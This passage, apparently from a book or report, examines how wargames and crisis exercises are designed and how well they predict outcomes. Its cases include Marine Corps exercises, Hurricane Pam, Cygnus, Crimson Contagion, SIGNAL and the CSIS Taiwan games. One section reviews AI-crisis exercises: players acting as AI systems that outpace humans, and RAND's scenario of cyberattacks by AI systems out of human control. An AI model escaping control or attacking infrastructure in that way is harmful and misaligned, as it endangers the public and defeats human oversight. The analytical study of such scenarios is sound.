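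According to Hanson, artillery and aircraft destroyed all seven rifle companies in the summer 2019 exercise before any of them met an opposing company. One company lost all its vehicles to artillery three times, each time after parking them close together. In the spring exercise, enemy aircraft first destroyed a battalion's forward command post, which was badly placed in the open, and the battalion commander "died" there. Some units did much better. British Royal Marines pushed the barrels of their howitzers through the windows of buildings, wheeled the guns out to fire, and scattered dummies made from hardware-store supplies. The Americans never destroyed all the real howitzers.

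Hanson blames part of this on the script. Nobody attacks in the live-fire defence exercise, so Marines dig holes without camouflage and wait for morning, and they do the same when an enemy really is coming. That is plausible, but he also blames the many years in which Marines had not needed to look up. He doesn't compare units that had taken the scripted course with units that had not, so it is hard to tell how much each cause contributed.

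The losses also depended on umpires, who had to decide that the parked company was dead because nobody fired real shells at it. A more sceptical umpire might have left half of it alive. The poor concealment doesn't depend on that judgement, since Hanson's photographs show vehicles in rows and men standing outside their camouflage nets. The play was also not entirely free. The summer exercise included a partial reset that returned casualties to their units, and the controllers kept putting the enemy's dead back into play because the scenario needed them.

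The Corps then made the event much larger. D. J. Furness, the commander of the 2nd Marine Division, asked for the exercise and brought 12,000 people and their equipment from North Carolina to fight "a thinking enemy" without air superiority. He wrote in *MWX 1-20 Summary from CG, 2d MARDIV* (Marine Corps Gazette, 2020) that the division's performance was far from perfect and that he could not imagine a better test. Afterwards he asked all the participants to publish what they had learned. In February 2023 two regiment-sized forces fought across more than 760,000 acres in what the U.S. Marine Corps (2023) called its largest unscripted wargame. *Going Dark* (You, 2025) shows a battalion taking part in the event two years later.

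In Hedgehog, a 2025 exercise in Estonia, Ukrainian drone operators playing the enemy reportedly defeated NATO units. When drones drop nothing, an umpire has to rule on whether they destroyed a tank, so the result depends partly on the umpiring. The defeat also means more if the defenders were free to jam the drones or shoot at them.

### Four remedies

The obvious reform is to have the Red team report to someone other than the plan's owner. Parts of the American system already work this way. Staff at the Naval War College and the Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory told GAO that they can resist pressure from sponsors because they sit outside the sponsors' chain of command. Downes-Martin would also take control of the game's funding away from the sponsor. But the Naval War College can meet only about 40 percent of the demand for its games, and sponsors it turns away may go to a contractor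 who wants their business.

In 2022 the Washington think tank CNAS proposed a single wargaming centre for the whole Defense Department in *The DOD Needs a Joint Wargaming Center*. According to Defense One (2022), the centre would report to the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, whose office would align its work with the decisions of the council that approves military requirements. This would free games from control by the navy or the air force, but would put them under an office that has its own decisions to defend.

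Independence also doesn't help a Red team that doesn't know how to fight. The U.S. Marine Corps now partly addresses this with a 45-day exercise that prepares an infantry battalion to play the enemy in a six-day battle. That much practice may make the battalion harder to beat than the real enemy, which is preferable to making the test too easy.

Setting the rules before play stops controllers from inventing a rescue, but it also leaves any mistakes in the rules in place. A computer program that the Naval War College once used to decide outcomes in a student game gave American aircraft only 25 percent effectiveness at night. The figure dated from before pilots had night-vision goggles, and staff found the error only because Blue's air commanders kept complaining. Players also learn to exploit rules. One naval officer noticed that his training game switched from two-minute turns to 30-second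 turns whenever missiles were on the way. He kept his radars off until he saw the switch, then turned them on and fired.

Newer simulations leave less to umpires' discretion but may put pressure on a game's schedule. Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk's *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age* describes the Naval War College's Global 21, which brought more than 700 participants to Newport for nine 20-hour days. Detailed models helped umpires decide which ships each side could find and track, and stored the data for later analysis. But the models required more staff and computing power, and people had to make decisions while they ran. Compton and colleagues worry that designers will start to build a game's turns around the time a model takes to run. Live exercises face similar pressure to fit the times when ranges and transport aircraft are booked.

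Logging every overridden result is the easiest remedy and probably the most useful for the effort it takes. Rubel wants umpires to record their main assumptions, and Downes-Martin wants the report to name the source of every imposed change and its likely effects. In the example with the table, a commander who knew which wins were rescues could count them as losses and recover the figures for free play. The log can't show how the game would have continued without the rescue, and its accuracy depends on the honesty of the controllers who keep it. Rubel suggested a "wargaming inspector general" to watch major games and report on them.

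A log is also useless if nobody outside the game can read it, and the Pentagon has reported little progress to GAO on sharing wargame data. GAO made ten recommendations in 2023, and the department agreed with all of them. GAO has since closed three, after the Navy, Air Force and Space Force set standards for training or qualifying their wargaming staff. The Navy also secured intelligence support to help it represent Red. The seven still open include creating a common approach to sharing wargame data and assessing the risks of using outside providers. As of December 2025, the department had given GAO no update on either.

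Holding training and testing as separate events removes the conflict between them, because nobody has to rescue Blue during the test to keep the training on schedule. The Marines come close to this with a 31-day live-fire course and a free-play battle. But a separate test needs its own troops, range time and transport, and a commander who has provided all that will want his people to learn something from it. Even the free-play battle is officially a training event. A wargame around a map needs no range or aircraft, so its organisers have much less excuse for combining training with testing.

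## Tabletop exercises for pandemics, disasters and AI crises

Civil exercises usually simulate a flood, an epidemic or a power cut, so they seldom have a Red side that controllers might hold back to protect Blue. They can still fail by rehearsing the wrong emergency or by revealing a weakness that nobody repairs. Official reports document both failures in detail because officials in Louisiana, London and Washington each rehearsed a disaster shortly before a real one occurred.

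### Hurricane Pam

Much of New Orleans lies below sea level behind levees, which trap floodwater once it gets past them. In September 1998 Hurricane Georges was heading for Louisiana but turned away at the last moment. The state's emergency planners worked out what it would have done to the city, and in August 2000 they asked FEMA, the federal disaster agency, to pay for a plan. Money for an exercise arrived in March 2004, and they had to spend it by the end of September. *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of the US Senate's 2006 report on Hurricane Katrina, describes the project's repeated delays.

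The planners proposed 14 topics. FEMA found this too expensive, so the planners dropped six, including evacuation before the storm. Witnesses later said state plans and other studies already covered evacuation. Senator Susan Collins put more emphasis on funding. According to Government Executive's *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill* (2006), she told a hearing that the original plan was to simulate an evacuation from a storm that breached the levees, but funding cuts left a milder storm and no evacuation.

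In July 2004 more than 300 people spent a week in workshops on the response to "Pam", an imaginary slow-moving Category 3 hurricane. In the scenario, the storm flooded New Orleans, killed 67,000 people and left at least 200,000 needing evacuation after landfall. Planners normally write a plan before they exercise it, but Pam's planners had only six weeks to prepare, so they used the workshops to write the plan.

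The worst gap was transport. A follow-up session planned for September 2004 did not take place because FEMA could not find $15,000 for travel expenses. When the session finally met, in late July 2005, participants judged the work "less than 10% done" once they counted buses and people. They wanted 600 buses and 1,200 drivers standing by 50 hours before a storm. The city's emergency chief told them he had reserved buses but lacked qualified drivers. The contractor sent FEMA a draft transport plan on 27 August, two days before Katrina struck. No level of government had arranged the buses, and almost no time remained to gather them.

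Rescuers did use other parts of the unfinished plan. They took people from the floodwater to the nearest dry ground, as the workshops had proposed, and some went on to medical triage centres, which were also part of the Pam plan. But with no buses to collect them, many of those rescued waited for days without food or water.

The Hurricane Pam exercise projected more than thirty times as many deaths as Katrina caused, which was fewer than 2,000. The error did little harm because the need for buses depended on how many people the flood would trap, and the planners had estimated that number roughly correctly.

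### Cygnus and Alice

Exercise Cygnus, in October 2016, tested Britain's readiness for pandemic influenza. Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2017) calls it a command post exercise, in which participants worked from their usual offices where possible instead of around one table. More than 950 people took part over three days, and the exercise centred on four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee. The scenario opened in the seventh week of the pandemic, with a vaccine on order but not yet available. Up to half the population would catch the disease, and 200,000 to 400,000 more people than usual would die.

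The evaluators recorded 22 detailed lessons and concluded that Britain's plans and capabilities were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Hospitals, care homes and mortuaries could not expand quickly enough, and the plan to free hospital beds by moving patients into social care would need far more support for the care system.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, published in July 2024, traces what happened to these lessons. Ministers discussed the exercise in February 2017, but the record of their meeting does not mention the exercise's main conclusion. They set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, which was due to finish in early 2018. The board produced a draft emergency bill and made progress on handling large numbers of deaths. From November 2018 it did not meet for a year, while officials prepared for Britain to leave the European Union without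 a deal. In June 2020, work on 14 of the 22 lessons was still incomplete.

Oliver Dowden, a Cabinet Office minister at the time, argued that preparing to leave the EU had made Britain "match fit" for Covid-19, because the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff whom it could redeploy. The preparations also improved stocks of medicines. But the Covid-19 Inquiry found that the board would have missed its deadline even without this work, because it had been short of staff from its first year.

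Cygnus simulated an influenza pandemic, whereas Britain later faced Covid-19, for which it had no vaccine on order. The exercise also began too late in its imaginary outbreak for anyone to practise stopping the spread, which the government eventually tried to do with a lockdown.

Exercise Alice, held in February 2016, had come closer to the right threat. It dealt with an outbreak of MERS, a deadly disease caused by another coronavirus, that grew from three patients to 50 confirmed cases with about 650 contacts. Participants discussed how South Korea had quarantined some 17,000 people the year before. Their 12 actions included a plan for expanding testing, a paper on South Korea, and a comparison of the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation. The health department never assigned the actions to anyone, and the paper and the comparison were never finished. Nobody in the department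 considered the two exercises together and asked how Britain would slow a new disease that spread like influenza but had no vaccine.

Even if officials had acted on every lesson from Cygnus, Britain would probably have entered 2020 with better plans for care homes but still without mass testing or contact tracing. The Inquiry found that no exercise in any of the four nations had practised either.

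### Crimson Contagion

The American exercise came much closer to the event. HHS, the federal health department, led four days of play in August 2019, which it describes in its *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020). Nineteen federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals took part, and more than 35 emergency operations centres opened for the exercise. In the scenario, tourists flying home from China spread a new bird flu, and doctors first detected it in the United States in Chicago. Forecasters in the game expected 110 million Americans to fall ill and 586,000 to die.

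The main weakness was in government. HHS was supposed to lead the response, but it had no power to assign tasks to other departments and no money to pay them. The law that releases FEMA's disaster fund did not clearly cover a pandemic. HHS would have to ask Congress for the more than $10 billion it would need immediately for vaccines and other supplies. American factories could not make enough masks, needles or drugs, and in a pandemic other countries would be buying the same imports. Players were unsure how far the government could use the Defense Production Act to make companies produce what it needed.

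Much of this happened. President Trump signed an $8.3 billion emergency spending bill on 6 March 2020. A week later he declared an emergency under the disaster law that had confused the players, and FEMA soon took over the lead from HHS. About 350,000 Americans died of Covid-19 that year and more than a million by mid-2022, so the forecast of deaths was the right order of magnitude.

The scenario was still easier than Covid-19 in important ways. The flu responded to an existing class of antiviral drugs, and the government had a stockpiled vaccine that could serve as a first dose, though it did not match the virus. Play also began 47 days after the first American case. Laboratories confirmed the first American case of Covid-19 on 20 January 2020, so the equivalent date was 7 March. By then faulty test kits had held up testing for most of February, a problem the exercise left out.

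HuffPost, relaying a New York Times investigation, reported that the Trump administration did little about many of the lessons. That is a weaker criticism than the one against Britain, because HHS dated its report January 2020 and nobody could have built mask factories by March, though settling which department was in charge would have been much quicker. According to the HHS report, players in earlier events in the series had also been confused about the disaster law.

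### Two failures with different remedies

| Exercise | Time before the real event | What the scenario got wrong | What was still not fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Pam | 13 months | Far too many deaths | Buses for people rescued from the flood |
| Cygnus | 39 months | Influenza, with play starting in week seven | 14 of 22 lessons, with social care a persistent gap |
| Crimson Contagion | 5 months | Influenza, with play starting on day 47 | Federal authority, money and supplies |

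Better scenarios would not have supplied the buses, and following up the Cygnus list more diligently would not have supplied contact tracers. The weaknesses that carried over best from the exercises to the real disasters concerned things needed in any large emergency, such as transport, spare beds and a department with the power to lead. Lessons specific to the imagined threat carried over badly. An organiser who doubts the scenario can therefore still put some trust in the general findings.

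An exercise doesn't provide the money or attention needed to act on its findings. Shipshape, an exercise held in 2003 after the first British case of SARS, had already raised contact tracing, quarantine, protective equipment and care homes. The British government went on holding exercises and writing reports, which the Inquiry says became "an end in themselves". Matt Hancock, the health secretary from 2018, told the Inquiry that he had found the existence of the readiness board reassuring. An exercise can therefore make a government less safe if ministers assume that the problems it found are fixed because a committee exists to follow them up.

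### Pegasus

Britain's next national pandemic exercise, Pegasus, took place in autumn 2025 and involved all four UK nations and thousands of participants. According to a ministerial statement to Parliament that November, the disease was a new enterovirus from a fictional island. Most enteroviruses cause mild illness, but some cause meningitis or paralysis. The organisers no longer assumed that the pandemic would be influenza. The exercise's three phases covered emergence, containment and mitigation, so participants could practise the early weeks that Cygnus left out.

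Local responders found problems in Solaris, a preparatory tabletop exercise. The MJ's *Pandemic pandemonium* reports that feedback from 17 local resilience forums, the partnerships of councils and emergency services that plan for disasters, mentioned inconsistent guidance and a shortage of resources.

Little else about the findings is public. The Inquiry had recommended a report within three months of the end of any civil exercise and an action plan within six, so the deadline depends on when Pegasus ended. In a reply recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Infectious Diseases* (2025), a health minister said that a fourth phase, on recovery, was still to come in 2026. In the House of Lords the following month, the government promised the report for the winter (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The UK government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, published in March 2026 to replace the 2011 influenza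 strategy, draws on early findings and also gives winter 2026 as the date for the full report.

That is at least a year after the live phases. There is a case for waiting, since a pandemic includes recovery, but in a year officials forget details and change jobs, and outsiders cannot press for fixes they have not heard about. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, learned of Exercise Alice only in 2022, through the Inquiry. Its chief executive said that knowing about the quarantine question would have changed local planning.

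### What a discussion leaves untested

The organisers of a civil exercise usually choose in advance a single threat for the plan to face, and that threat does not react to the players. In the notation used earlier for a plan's worst case, *T* has one member. This matters even when the threat is a virus, which has no strategy. If someone in Cygnus had been free to ask what would happen if the drugs failed, or if people spread the disease before they felt ill, the players would have had to depart from the influenza plan. The Inquiry found that people rarely asked such "what if" questions.

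It recommends that a red team of outside experts, including economists and social scientists, challenge the planning of each exercise. This should produce better scenarios, but it would not challenge the plan during play. If officials announce that buses are on their way, for example, nobody would be there to say that the drivers have left town. An exercise could go further and let a small team alter the disease between turns, within limits set by virologists, or play the public and decide who obeys the rules.

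Exercises also miss flaws when relevant people are absent. Only eight of the 42 local resilience forums took part in Cygnus. For the Inquiry, two experts on health inequality examined the papers of 12 British exercises and found no mention of the particular needs of vulnerable people.

A discussion also tests what people say they would do, while a live test can check whether they do it, at least for one step. *Patient-zero Drill Put Health Facilities to the Test* (LampLighter, autumn 2026), a forum post quoting Ars Technica, described actors with make-up and fake symptoms who walked into 73 health facilities. Forty percent of the facilities failed. A tabletop exercise with their managers might well have found a correct procedure in every one.

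### Whether exercises improve performance

The evidence that exercises improve the response to a real disaster is weak. Officials who took part in Pam told the Senate that the response to Katrina would have been worse without it, and the triage centres support their claim. But some of these officials had organised the exercise, one ran the company FEMA had hired for it, and nobody can observe how the response in New Orleans would have gone without it.

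Research on health workers has a similar weakness. A 2017 review by Elena Skryabina and colleagues found that emergency exercises generally left participants more knowledgeable and confident, though most studies relied on participants' own reports. Her team later studied staff who had treated victims of the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing, and those who had taken part in exercises felt better prepared. However, hospitals may send their most motivated staff to exercises, and staff who feel better prepared may not save more patients.

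### Exercises on AI crises

Exercises about AI crises have no real event like Hurricane Katrina to be checked against, because nothing on the scale they portray has happened. The one with the longest published record is Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which teams lead governments and technology companies through years of rapid progress in AI. The teams choose policies and research investments, and facilitators simulate the rest of the world. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, draws on 43 games played over four years. It reports that races between teams were destabilising, that international agreements emerged but were hard to keep robust, and that cybersecurity and sudden crises could change the course of a game.

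The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, ran about 25 tabletop exercises while writing *AI 2027*, its April 2025 scenario of AI systems that speed up AI research until they surpass humans. Players take roles such as the American president, the head of the leading company and the Chinese leadership, and someone also plays the AI systems, so the exercise has an active opponent, which most civil exercises lack. But the person playing a superhuman AI can use only moves that a human thinks of, an extreme case of Schelling's limit.

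RAND adapted its "Day After" format, developed in the 1990s for nuclear crises, to AI crises. In a scenario called Robot Insurgency, players advise the American president after destructive cyberattacks that could be the work of a foreign state or of AI systems out of human control. The best response depends on who or what is responsible, and players have to act before they know. RAND's recommendations included building the means to identify the attacker quickly. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, held two narrower exercises with AI companies in 2024 on security incidents involving AI, then published a playbook in January 2025 for sharing information about such incidents.

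Some findings from such exercises can be verified without a real crisis. If players cannot say who has the legal power to order a company to shut down a model, a lawyer can check the statutes, just as anyone could have checked HHS's powers in 2019. It is equally easy to find out whether officials have a phone number for their Chinese counterparts.

Claims about how AI systems or rival governments would behave are much weaker. The tendency towards a race in forty-three games may reflect something about AI, or only the designers' choice to give teams points of comparison and a clock. The AI Futures Project's exercises helped shape its scenario, so any later exercises that start from that scenario and reach similar outcomes would not independently confirm it. Organisers could learn more by changing one assumption at a time, such as how easily one side can verify what the other is building, and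 replaying the game to see whether the race still happens.

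## Controlled experiments and repeated games

Some researchers run games as experiments, changing one assumption and playing again. Others have tested whether acting out a conflict helps people predict how it will end, which requires conflicts that are already over.

### Role-playing disputes that had already ended

In 1999 the New Zealand government split its electricity generator into three companies. Executives at a competitor, Contact Energy, wanted to know how the new companies would behave, so they took on the companies' roles in a series of trading simulations. The executives ignored the results because they contradicted their beliefs about the market so sharply. One of Contact's managers later said the exercise had "already foretold the future".

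Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, tells this story as background to a proper test. He used six real conflicts, four of them from earlier research by J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting specialist at the Wharton School. He chose cases that participants were unlikely to recognise, and disguised some of them.

Each role-player read a description of one person in the dispute, then a description of the dispute itself. The players met in groups and argued in character, usually for up to an hour. Each group then matched its decision to one of three to six possible outcomes on a printed list. Unaided judges, mostly students, read the same material and picked the outcome they thought most likely. So did a group of game theorists, who study strategic decisions mathematically. Counting Armstrong's earlier results, 933 role-players produced 158 decisions, 290 unaided judges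 made 207 forecasts, and 21 game theorists made 99. The table gives the percentage of decisions and forecasts that matched the actual outcome.

| Conflict | Blind guess | Unaided judges | Game theorists | Role-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' protest over government support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| Philco Corporation's proposal for a commercial partnership | 33 | 5 | 31 | 75 |
| American football players' pay | 25 | 27 | 29 | 60 |
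| A steel company's investment | 33 | 29 | 22 | 59 |
| A drug company's dispute with its consumers | 20 | 34 | 84 | 76 |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 68 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 27 | 28 | 37 | 64 |

The Philco case comes closest to testing a plan, because the company had made a proposal and needed to know how the other side would respond. Three-quarters of the role-playing groups arrived at the actual response, a long-term commitment. Most game theorists expected a short trial, and almost none of the unaided judges got it right.

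Green cites an earlier experiment by Armstrong and a colleague in which judges who read the role descriptions forecast no better than judges who did not. The improvement from role-playing apparently came from dealing with another person who wanted something else. This is the best experimental support for McCarty Little's point about the enemy in the next room.

The weak point is that the 158 role-plays covered only six disputes, and the aim is to generalise to other disputes. Role-players beat the unaided judges in all six. If the two methods were equally good, that would happen one time in 64, so it probably wasn't luck. But the six were not a random sample of disputes. In the artists' and Philco cases the judges did much worse than blind guessing, which means that most people thought the real outcome was unlikely. A collection with many surprising outcomes makes ordinary judgement look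 worse than it usually is. In Armstrong's four older conflicts the role-players led the judges by 42 percentage points on average, and in the two that Green added they led by 22.

The game theorists may also have been a poor sample. Green wrote to 558, and only 21 sent forecasts. Several declined because they thought their theory did not fit the problems. *Assessing Game Theory* (Armstrong, 2002) replied that the biases in the design favoured game theory. Armstrong set aside the drug case, in which the role-players all belonged to the company's board and no consumers took part. In the other five cases, role-players were right 61 percent of the time and game theorists 28 percent, which was no better than chance. Armstrong is hardly neutral, however, because he supplied much of the data.

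In *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (2004), Green reported a second round with eight conflicts. Role-players got 62 percent right, compared with 32 percent for students judging unaided and 31 percent for game theorists. The role-players kept their advantage from the first round, but the game theorists lost their small lead over the students. The same researcher ran both rounds and reused five of the conflicts, so the second is not an independent replication.

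Even if the results are taken at face value, a single role-play was wrong more than a third of the time. Repetition helped a lot, because a majority of the groups chose the real outcome in five of the six original conflicts. Repetition was also cheap. Green estimated that writing up a dispute takes about a week and that each role-play with students costs about as much as an hour of an expert's time.

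A more serious limit for one-shot plans is that every group had to choose from a printed list of outcomes that included the right one. The experiments therefore show that playing out a conflict helps people pick the most likely of several known results, but they can't show that it reveals a result nobody had thought of, which was Schelling's reason for playing games.

### Games run as experiments

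Green could mark his players' answers as right or wrong, but nobody can do that for a nuclear crisis, so researchers who study nuclear crises compare groups of players with one another. They assign players to groups at random, give the groups games that differ in only one respect, and attribute differences in play to that change.

In *Wargaming for International Relations Research*, Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022) set out a research agenda that includes designing new games and analysing the records of old ones. The largest game from their programme is about cyberattacks on the networks leaders use to control nuclear weapons. Most scholars who write on the subject fear that a country with a vulnerable network might launch early, before it loses the ability to launch.

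Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, put 580 players into 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of an invented country. In the first scenario, a rival of equal strength stirs up a revolt in a border region and takes it over. In the second, the rival invades and considers using nuclear weapons first. The researchers varied whether teams learned that they could probably disable the rival's nuclear launches by cyberattack (an "exploit") and whether they learned that the rival could probably do this to them (a "vulnerability"). The two descriptions used almost the same wording, including the doubts about how long the effect would last.

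| What the team was told | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| It has an exploit and no vulnerability | 41% | 21% |
| It has both | 38% | 11% |
| It has a vulnerability and no exploit | 28% | 0% |
| It has neither | 28% | 0% |

Vulnerable teams did not rush to launch, and many of their players wrote that doubts about their own weapons made them more careful. Teams with an exploit took more risks and often planned to combine the cyberattack with strikes on the rival's nuclear forces. Vulnerability was still dangerous, because some teams responded to it by giving launch authority to lower-ranking commanders or to machines.

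The alert figures differ only moderately. Nuclear use was rare, occurring in 9 percent of the second-scenario games, or ten teams at most, so the 21 percent comes from a handful of cabinets. The researchers deliberately made the exploit far more powerful than a real one is likely to be, so that if even such a weapon had no effect, they could rule out an effect from weaker ones. A positive result is harder to apply to real weapons.

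No one played the rival. Each team wrote a response plan, and the second scenario began the same way whatever the team had done in the first. Schneider and colleagues left out opponents and umpires so that they could compare the teams directly. The exercise barely meets Perla's definition of a wargame, because players' decisions never shape later events. It can measure what a cabinet wants to do in its first hours, but not what happens after the enemy responds.

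### SIGNAL

SIGNAL is an online game with live opponents. Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, the University of California, Berkeley and other institutions built it to find out whether smaller, more precise nuclear weapons make nuclear war more likely. Three players, two of them with nuclear weapons, run invented countries on a map of hexagons for five rounds and score points for the cities, resources and territory they keep. In each round, the players place tokens where they might act, lay cards face down, bargain and threaten over chat, then take turns playing the cards.

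*Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* (Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team removed anything that might bias the players. Fixed rules replaced umpires. No country is red, because players might associate the colour with a familiar enemy. No country resembles a real one on the map, because early tests showed that even a superficial likeness changed how people played. The rules attach no special penalty to nuclear weapons, so any taboo against using them has to come from the players. By the end of 2019 the team had data from 447 online games, which took about an hour each, and 32 games of the board version, which took four hours each.

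In *Evidence of the unthinkable*, Reddie and Goldblum (2023) analysed 425 of these games. The nuclear powers had only large weapons in 209 games and also had smaller ones in the other 216. Adding the smaller weapons raised the odds of nuclear use by 2 percent, which was not statistically significant. Some players may have fired in the last round because nobody could retaliate afterwards. With that round excluded, the increase was 24 percent, which was also not statistically significant.

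The researchers then gave 208 people a questionnaire with similar crises and asked what they would advise. This time the smaller weapons mattered. Reddie and Goldblum's regression figures imply that about 33 percent of respondents recommended nuclear use when they had only large weapons, and about 64 percent when they had both kinds. However, respondents could tick as many options as they liked, and the difference was no longer significant when the researchers counted only each person's first choice. Respondents also risked nothing by ticking a box, whereas a player in SIGNAL has to spend resources on the attack and face two opponents who can hit back. The game therefore seems the better guide, but nuclear weapons have been used in only one war, so there is no real-world result to settle the question.

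The same figures show how much a game's results depend on its design. Someone used a nuclear weapon in roughly 73 percent of SIGNAL games, against 9 percent in the cabinet game, even though the cabinets faced an invasion and a nuclear threat. SIGNAL's players were competing for points on a fictional map, and nuclear cards cost about as much as ordinary ones. The cabinets had to agree on a plan in writing, and one player reported being "overruled and impeached as head of executive" for wanting to use the arsenal. Neither percentage measures how often real leaders would use nuclear weapons. Comparisons between conditions within one game are more trustworthy, because whatever is artificial about the game affects both groups.

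### Stand-ins for leaders

Most of Green's role-players were university students. For the nurses' dispute, he also recruited two groups with relevant experience, including union negotiators, managers and professional mediators. Neither group reached a settlement in an hour and a half of talks, but both then correctly predicted the outcome. Two groups are too few to compare with twenty.

Schneider and colleagues had more experienced players, of whom 56 percent had worked for at least fifteen years, 27 percent had government experience and 16 percent called themselves nuclear experts. SIGNAL drew on students, national security professionals and workers recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for pay. Reddie and Goldblum found negligible differences in overall nuclear use between games with more and fewer expert players. In CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*,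 an experiment on crises between nuclear powers, every player had at least ten years of experience in national security. Varying what they knew about the rival's use of artificial intelligence had no observable effect on their strategy.

These results are weaker evidence than they appear to be that students, who are easier to recruit, can stand in for generals. A specialist who spends an hour on a computer game with a hexagonal map may behave like a student because the game gives him no way to use what he knows. The experts, too, have mostly advised on such decisions or studied them, without having to take responsibility for one. Reddie (2024) still listed the choice between elite and ordinary players among the method's open questions.

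### One invasion, 24 times

These experiments were designed to test theories. The best-known attempt to play a single military operation repeatedly is a series of Taiwan games from CSIS, the Washington research institute. *The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023) describes 24 runs of a game in which players fought a Chinese invasion of the island set in 2026. According to Military Times' *In think tank's Taiwan war game, US beats China at high cost*, the players were retired officers, think-tank experts and government officials.

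Each turn represented three and a half days, and most games covered three to four weeks of war. Vermilion China's *CSIS Wargame Analysis*, a newsletter article, explains how the designers wrote the combat rules. They based some rules on analogies with past operations and calculated others from hit probabilities, the chance that a given weapon destroys a given target, much as in the convoy example with dice.

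In most scenarios, the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the landing and Taiwan kept its autonomy. American and allied forces lost tens of thousands of people, along with hundreds of aircraft and dozens of ships. China also lost heavily, but the report warned that the United States might win "a pyrrhic victory" and suffer more than China in the long run.

The variations are the most useful part of the series because they show which assumptions the result depends on. Besides a base case, Cancian and colleagues ran pessimistic and optimistic versions, one in which Taiwan fought alone, and a bleak one named Ragnarok. The outcomes ranged from a quick Chinese defeat through a long stalemate to a Chinese victory. The most important assumption is that the United States joins the fighting quickly. The South China Morning Post highlighted the warning that there would be no "Ukraine model",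 in which allies send weapons but keep their own troops at home. American aircraft also need to fly from bases in Japan, which the Japanese government would have to allow.

A planner can act on findings like these. For example, he can ask Tokyo about the bases, and he can see why the answer matters without trusting the games' casualty figures.

Critics doubted the CSIS result. The Washington Times (2023) reported that, according to analysts and game organisers, China often wins the American military's secret games. Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours a more restrained foreign policy, called the CSIS outcome conceivable but thought the war could well go differently. Cancian and colleagues discussed the secret games in a section of their report. They also published their assumptions, so critics can identify the ones they reject, which nobody outside the Pentagon can do for the secret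 games. The secret games may start from harsher conditions to put American staffs under strain, in which case the two sets of results need not conflict.

The 24 runs are also spread over five kinds of scenario, an average of fewer than five each. Under the failure-rate formula given earlier, even five successes in a row are compatible with a plan that fails almost half the time. Pooling all the runs would reduce the statistical uncertainty, but the pool mixes different wars, and "most scenarios" depends on which scenarios the designers chose to include.

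More runs would not fix a bad rule either. Rohrer (2023), in *Validating the Microcosm in Experimental Wargaming*, points out that if the designers left something essential out of a game, the results of every replay may be biased. A rule that makes American missiles too accurate would help the defenders in all 24 games. Rohrer suggests playing battles whose results are known, or predicting a coming battle and checking the prediction afterwards. A match would still not prove each assumption right, since two errors can cancel out. No past battle closely resembles an invasion of Taiwan, but designers can check individual rules, such as how quickly an army can unload over a beach.

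In 2025, CSIS applied the method to a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, with 26 runs. In the opening described at CSIS's *Report Launch*, the Chinese coast guard and maritime militia start to board and seize merchant ships bound for Taiwan. The organisers wanted to know how Taiwan could react, and whether and how the United States would intervene. Energy was Taiwan's weakest point, because the island imports nearly all its fuel and stores only enough natural gas for a week or two. People can check this without a game, as they can the aluminium shortage, but they can't check how far the two sides would escalate. The organisers fixed the level of escalation beforehand in most runs and left it to the players in only a few. The fixed runs let them see what each level of force would do to shipping, but could not show whether a Chinese leader would stop at that level.

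### Repetition against surprise

*Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (Emery, 2021) describes how two divisions at RAND built rival political-military games in the 1950s. One division treated international politics as a science that could be predicted with numbers, while the other treated it as an art and used games to study intuition and judgement. The quantitative approach came to dominate.

A researcher comparing two games needs to know that they differed only in the way intended. That means fixing the scenario, the rules and the list of permitted moves, and removing the umpire, whose rulings might vary between games. Letchford and colleagues acknowledge that they gave up battlefield realism to do this, and they kept the rules short enough to learn quickly. Each SIGNAL player has a fixed menu that includes building, defending, attacking by land or sea, firing missiles and launching cyberattacks.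 The game has no card for closing a sea lane by frightening insurers, as Iran did in 2026, so no player could try it.

| Games | Runs | Live opponent | How much players could invent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green's first set of role-plays | 158, on six conflicts | In five of the six conflicts | Anything in conversation, but the result had to match a listed outcome |
| Schneider's cabinet game | 115 teams, in four conditions | No | Sixteen listed actions, plus a written plan |
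| SIGNAL | 425, in two conditions | Yes | Bargains and threats, but only listed moves |
| CSIS invasion series | 24, in five kinds of scenario | Yes | Orders that the combat rules could resolve |

Tight rules still leave some room for creativity. A chess master can surprise an opponent who knows every legal move, and SIGNAL's players bluffed, formed alliances and broke them. But generals defeated by surprise have often faced a method they had not considered possible. In the notation used earlier, a tight game measures *v*(*p*, *o*) more reliably than a loose one for replies that the designers have already put in *T*, but a loose game gives Red a chance to add a reply to *T*.

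Even under strict rules, some SIGNAL players ignored the goals the designers had set. A few tried to arrange a peaceful three-way tie, which the scoring makes impossible, and others provoked their opponents for fun or fired nuclear weapons at random. The format may also have affected the results. The three countries won about equally often online, but the non-nuclear country won considerably more often on the board. There may have been too few board games to judge, however.

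A design can keep some of both advantages. Schneider and colleagues asked each team to choose from sixteen listed actions, which they could count, and to describe its plan in its own words. In the second scenario, a little over 30 percent of the teams that had not been given a cyber exploit wrote one into their plans. An ordinary questionnaire would not have recorded this, and an umpire in a strict game would have disallowed the move. This was one of the more revealing results because it showed how much confidence the players brought with them.

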